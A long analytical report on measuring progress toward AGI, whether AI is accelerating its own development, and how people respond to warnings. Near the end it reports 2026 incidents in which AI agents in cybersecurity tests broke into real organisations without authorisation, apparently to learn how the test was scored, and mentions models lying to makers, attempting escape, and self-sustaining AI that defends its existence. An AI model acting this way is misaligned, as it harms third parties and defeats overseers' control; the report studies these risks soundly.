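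ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It uses the standard scaffolding to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted score is a better guide to what customers can do with the model, because OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products. Comparing one kind of score with the other gives a misleading measure of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. With the standard scaffolding for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months.

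Astra also learned quickly by human standards. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapted scaffolding, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones.

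These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence of general competence. ARC Prize had earlier written, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, that the games require the same abilities as real-world tasks, such as planning and adapting to something new. But the organization does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and real work often has neither. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games, which would have given the models knowledge that the human testers lacked and made Chollet's comparison unfair.

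### Ten abilities, one total

A different approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and check a model for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, excludes physical skills, and is scaled so that 100 points represents a well-educated adult.

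| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of memory storage are easy for most people. In one, the model has to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. In another, it has to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests and on avoiding false answers when it retrieved knowledge.

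Developers can hide such weaknesses without removing them, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's input to make up for its lack of lasting memory, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these substitutes become expensive and fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. The scaffolding that raised Astra's score also compensated for weaknesses in the model, though it worked extremely well for a single game.

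*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an average, so strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for processing speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that even a system with a total of 90 would be badly impaired without long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

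A person can also do well on intelligence tests and still be unable to live independently. Henry Molaison, an American, had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of events and needed care for the rest of his life. His average test score would have been a poor guide to whether he could hold a job.

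Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give weaknesses too much weight. A zero in any domain would make the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite their obvious differences. The list of domains is also based on how abilities correlate in people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on others. GPT-5 scores ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so this pattern is a poor guide to machines.

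In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model more than a year old. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed since then. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for working out a hidden rule from feedback, which is much of what Astra did in the ARC games. But that ability is worth only one point out of 100, so mastering it fully would hardly change the total.

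### Whole jobs

Real jobs require many abilities at once. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers had spent an average of about 29 hours on each project. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

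The best agent produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 did so for 1.7%, although it had earned more than half the points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Agents often delivered damaged files, left parts out or produced work below a professional standard. These agents date from 2025, so the result is an outdated guide to what current systems can do. It still shows that a model can have many of the abilities a job needs and almost never finish the job.

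Newer agents do much better on a different set of professional tasks. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programming agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 53.6 points out of 100 on the 152 tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and fully passed 30.6% of them. If a full pass is worth 100 points, the agent averaged about 33 on the rest. Partly finished work can help an employee who knows how to complete it, but the employee is still needed.

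Models have improved fastest at using an ordinary computer. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on 369 tasks in programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers. At its launch, people completed about 72% and the best model about 12%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. Most of these tasks take a person minutes, so an agent that matches people on them may still be unable to do the work of an office assistant, who also has to decide which tasks need doing.

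Research is a harder test because there is no answer to copy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the agents' good engineering and poor research fit the evidence from coding, where models were weakest at work that needs judgement.

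Claims about what models can't do also go out of date quickly. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued that models fell short partly because they couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen. Todd's other examples, such as leading a company or making a sandwich, are harder to dismiss.

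### The last 20%

Bengio and colleagues note that language models can answer expert questions in science and still struggle to reason about physical space. This unevenness can mislead users about when to trust a model. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants used GPT-4. They completed more work and did it better on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but the danger remains as long as users can't tell whether a task is within a model's abilities.

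Unevenness also makes progress hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Suppose, for example, that a system is competent in eight out of ten domains, and each job needs some of the ten, chosen at random. The system can do 80% of the jobs that need one domain, 47% of those that need three, and 22% of those that need five. If it lacks a domain that every job needs, as lasting memory might be, it can't do any of them.

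The same arithmetic means that progress could seem slow and then speed up sharply. Closing one of the two gaps would let the system do 50% of the jobs that need five domains, and closing the other would let it do all of them. Nobody knows whether the remaining gaps in today's models will close that easily. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores for vision, hearing and reasoning all rose from zero, but the score for memory storage did not change.

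### Reliability over many steps

A system can also have every skill a job needs and still fail because its errors compound. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) if its errors are independent and never corrected.

The calculation gives too low a figure when the agent can notice its mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of them and gets one more try at each, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 36% to 79%. This helps explain why agents do so well at programming, where they can find errors by running tests. They may get no such feedback on other tasks, such as when they book the wrong hotel.

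Multiplying per-step success rates also gives the wrong answer when errors cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others. It gets 95% of steps right and also completes 95% of its tasks. Real agents seem to fall between this case and one where errors are independent. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of error per minute of work, its 50% time horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model failed at short tasks more often than a constant error rate would imply, which suggests that it had trouble with particular kinds of task.

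An employer can manage an agent's errors more easily when they occur predictably on certain kinds of assignments, because the employer can learn not to give the agent those assignments. If the errors are random, someone has to check all of the agent's work.

### Does serious harm require general competence?

Many harms need only some of the abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. The same researchers name several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run complex attacks on power grids or banks. Sarma and colleagues also warn that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however it is defined. Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, though no one had shown that it could run a company. When criminals used weaker models against real organisations, the criminals supplied the motive and chose the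 victims.

A person can fill a model's gaps in this way, so their combined competence is often what matters. The best direct test of this for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other only the internet.

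Access to the models made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Those with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though this could be chance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

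The trial is good evidence that models' high scores on biology questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the completion rate, so it is poor evidence that models gave the novices no help. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked, or about the much stronger models of 2026.

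General competence matters more for harms that a system would have to cause on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "self-sustaining" AI as one that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system would have to remember what it had done, recover from its mistakes and handle situations nobody had planned for, over months rather than hours. Tests have found the largest gaps in these areas, which is a real reason to think that today's models could not sustain themselves. The gaps are much less of a reason to feel safe from computer attacks, which may take a single night, and scaffolding can already make up for some of the missing memory.

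## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A system needs fewer abilities to help with AI research than to survive on its own for months. AI research is done on computers, much of it is programming, and researchers can often find out quickly whether a change has helped. Models could therefore become very good at it while still doing badly at ordinary office work. Many researchers watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development more closely than for any other warning sign, because faster AI research leaves less time to respond to everything else.

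Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away at the current pace of research, and a government needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If AI doubles that pace, the ability arrives in two years, before the agency exists. The public may not notice the change in time, because companies use new models in their own laboratories before they sell them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

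METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal surveys, its records of training compute and staffing, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

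METR's overall conclusion is more cautious. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who look for an effect often find one, so these researchers' low expectations make the finding somewhat more credible.

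The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treated the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Those developers may have accelerated less, or METR may have missed progress in their unreleased models, since it had inside access only to Anthropic.

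The evidence that AI development is speeding up comes largely from unreleased models. Looking only at public models, one can argue, as thezvi concedes, that the pace hasn't changed apart from a jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and outsiders can't test them.

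METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This counts against a suggestion in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that the jump with Mythos Preview came from an unusually large model and might be temporary. The article also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which METR's finding doesn't rule out.

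METR's rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. The comparison could exaggerate the speed-up if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if its models are improving less at work that is hard to check. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently. If they did, an average over the past year would be too low.

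Almost nobody else can check these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

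Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models. METR describes the method behind the 1.9, so that figure deserves more trust than the 80%, which is a judgement about evidence few people have seen.

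### Nearly twice as fast

Anthropic's own public estimates were lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company estimated in its August risk report that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In September it still hadn't found a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

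METR's 1.9 covers progress from every cause, while Anthropic was asking how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. METR also had later data. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an overall acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

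These differences don't fully excuse the August report. Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" what was happening. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

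METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Plausible estimates of the speedup in research range from 1.3 to 3 times. Nobody can therefore say exactly when the pace doubles, and a company that waits for proof may act many months late.

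### What the companies count

AI companies also publish measures of how much research work their models do. The figures below are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
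| Speed-up that Claude achieved in an internal test on training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |

The first two rows come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's own publications. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research AI had led. Tom's Hardware reports the test on training code, in which a model tries to make a given program run faster. A computer can time the result at once, so the test suits AI unusually well and shows little about research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

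In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave even higher numbers, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. That survey had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Such polls are therefore poor evidence that the risk is either low or high.

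OpenAI says that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### When half the work becomes ten times faster

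A large gain in coding can produce a much smaller gain in research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 50 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 55, so the whole is 1.8 times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8

If coding takes up 50 days of a 100-day research project, eliminating that time would make the project only twice as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to shorten the time spent choosing questions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments.

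But researchers don't have to keep the same mix of work. When code is cheap, they can try an idea instead of debating it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with a standard economic formula, assuming that researchers originally spent half their time on code:

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write longer programs. In METR's trial with open-source developers, those who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If the true figure is about 1.8, eight times as many lines are equivalent to only 4.4 times as much code written without AI, and output rises by a factor of 2.1. Some of the extra code is also barely useful. Kwa estimates that output rises by a factor of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

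Researchers who work faster may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule for this:

pace of research = researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the overall pace, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast. The 1.8 is close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution, but both calculations depend on guesses, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

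By the same rule, if AI made employees four times as productive, the overall pace would be about 2.1 times what it would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that AI would have to be as useful as having everyone do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, at four times the speed, which it calls very unlikely.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

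One would expect the pace to double if AI were about to take over its own development, but also if AI made coding very fast and other work then set the limit. A pace that kept rising, from two to three to five times the old rate, without additional researchers or chips, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would expand the research workforce, which would then produce better systems that expand it further. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day's work by one researcher takes about 500,000. If models were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than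 today's, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million people.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with two numbers. One, λ, measures how much progress increases when research labour increases. The other, β, measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour, and

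growth rate of software quality = constant × quality^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today. If λ were 0.8 instead, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before.

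The evidence can't clearly separate these cases. In two of the three areas, the 90% intervals include values at which progress slows down. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, the estimates leave out most improvements made after pre-training, so the true returns could be higher.

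Chan and colleagues discuss other limits too. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't sustain an explosion. There isn't enough internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, although models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company that trains one model after another can complete at most about four a year. It could get around this limit by finding faster training methods or by continuing to improve the same model after pre-training.

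In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), the economists Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues asked when AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the gains from AI hadn't reached that point, but newer systems were probably getting close. METR's later assessment is consistent with this. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

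Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI accelerating its own development. His objection deserves serious consideration because real tasks matter more than benchmark scores, but it depends mostly on how reliably agents do short tasks.

Another objection is that a temporary boost may look like a feedback loop. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could raise their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from a low level. Once that spending is a large share of their computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. For this reason, the article predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic by October.

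### 2027 or 2050?

The AI Futures Project forecast in November that AI will outperform the leading AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The forecast assumes that research continues to be automated quickly. The researcher Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August reaches 100% in late 2027, but the last tasks are probably the hardest, so there is little reason to expect a straight line. In May, Clark, quoted by Futu, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%.

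Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizons in which AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on which of METR's growth rates one uses. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days gives a horizon of more than four years of full-time work by July 2028, while a doubling time of 196 days gives about a month.

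The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

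The two forecasts are about different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will beat the best people in one digital occupation, where computers can check much of the work. The institute's definition requires a system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including work such as teaching, managing and negotiating. Someone could expect the first event in 2027 and the second in 2050 without contradiction.

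That combination makes sense only if automated AI research doesn't speed up progress much. If AI took over all AI research at the end of 2027 and the calculation by Chan and colleagues held, progress would be ten times as fast by the middle of 2029. Twenty years of progress at today's pace would then take another two years, so even the institute's demanding standard might be met by about 2031. On these assumptions, the difference in definitions accounts for about four of the 23 years between the forecasts. If progress slowed after automation instead, the definitions could account for nearly all of the gap. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would speed up its own development.

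Some of the difference between the forecasts may also come from when people were asked. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment. In another 2026 publication, it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecast dates in the past. Its current forecast could be confirmed or refuted by the end of 2027, but not if companies deliberately slow down before then.

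## Whether people act on warnings: the record so far

Companies will slow down, or governments will make them slow down, only if the people in charge take some warning seriously. Some people expect society to do nothing until it is too late, because they think no sign will ever be clear enough. Others expect a gradual response, like the responses to other uncertain dangers. Both views can be checked against several episodes since 2019.

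### Smoke in a waiting room

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI, meaning AI with intelligence as general as a person's. People hesitate when they see smoke under a door but leave when an alarm rings, even though smoke is better evidence of fire because most alarms are false. He argued that an alarm creates common knowledge, in that everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

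He relied on an experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). The researchers asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

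If each of three students had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in three of eight groups, or 38%. The students apparently saw each other's calm faces and took them as a sign of safety.

Yudkowsky thought that people were reacting to AI in the same way, and that they could dispute every future sign. When a program masters a hard task, observers learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked, as happened with chess. Experts may not settle the matter, because even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw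 the first such reaction.

At one conference, most members of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave hesitant answers. He concluded that the researchers had very little basis for their confidence about the distant future, and that anyone waiting for a clear signal would wait too long.

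### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious. She doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, or that people need one before they act. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even when a fire alarm rang. She thinks real alarms work mostly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, or carrying the authority of a school or employer that has ordered everyone out.

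In her account, groups usually respond to danger step by step. Someone asks whether the others can smell something, someone else agrees, and a third person goes to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. In 1976, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. A few biologists worried about early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

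These cases show that people act on ambiguous evidence, but not that they act in time. The first paper on the ozone theory appeared in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted ozone-depleting chemicals worldwide. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough to allow that delay. Grace concedes that the usual process is not obviously adequate for AI.

The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the crowd was largest. This is compatible with the smoke experiment, because a fight is harder to mistake for something harmless and a larger crowd contains more potential helpers. If each of ten bystanders has an independent 20% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89% of the time.

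One person can report smoke or break up a drunken fight, but slowing down AI requires action by several competing companies. Hinton and Coxon could each speak out alone, but neither could stop a rival's training run. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much weaker if companies and governments take costly precautions while the danger is still in dispute, and Grace's is much weaker if they mostly talk.

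### GPT-2, a possible false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built a copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

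The warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 itself but more accurate about the technology, since later models did make convincing text nearly free. The caution may still have been useful despite the lack of misuse, because the nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and build detectors.

This case supports Grace's view. OpenAI took a precaution on evidence that most of its peers found unconvincing, and nothing like an alarm had made it respectable to do so. Yudkowsky would have expected the mockery that followed, but it came too late to prevent the decision.

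### The call for a pause in 2023

An open letter published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, called for all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one, though Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

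Governments did take smaller steps. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

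The letter therefore failed to achieve what it asked for. But together with the statement on extinction that followed in May, it made fear of AI much less embarrassing. Grace had suggested something similar in 2021, when she wrote that a public warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was. Yudkowsky's description of people too embarrassed to voice their fears no longer fits, now that heads of AI companies regularly voice theirs. He also expected experts to go on disagreeing, and they have.

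### The agents' unauthorised actions in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were harder to dismiss because they had real victims. They also differed from attacks in which criminals use AI, because nobody had told these agents to attack the organisations they broke into.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that an internal research model never meant for release played the main role. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had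 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

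Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the fire alarm argument in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models did these things in laboratory tests, they write, the response was "a collective shrug". They also doubt that a bigger shock would help, because Covid drew the whole world's attention to pandemics and governments still did not ban the riskiest experiments on viruses.

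The events of summer 2026 partly fit this prediction. People still disagreed about what the breaches meant, and LeCun, for one, blamed the companies' inexperience in cybersecurity. But OpenAI and Anthropic took the breaches seriously enough to stop commercially important work.

### What crossing a threshold led to

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance, when nobody is frightened, how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should then do. People can then follow the rule without looking scared. She recommends writing cautious policies the same way, long before an emergency. AI companies' capability thresholds are the closest equivalent.

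Under OpenAI's first thresholds, from December 2023, the company could keep developing a model only if safeguards brought its remaining risk below Critical, the highest level. A 2025 revision required safeguards for any model with Critical abilities, both during development and before release.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which it did in cybersecurity. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached it and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Standart reports that Astra refuses advanced requests, such as those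 for a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Crossing the highest threshold, Critical, therefore changed the terms of the model's release but did not prevent it. This is compatible with OpenAI's rules, which made Critical abilities a reason for stronger safeguards.

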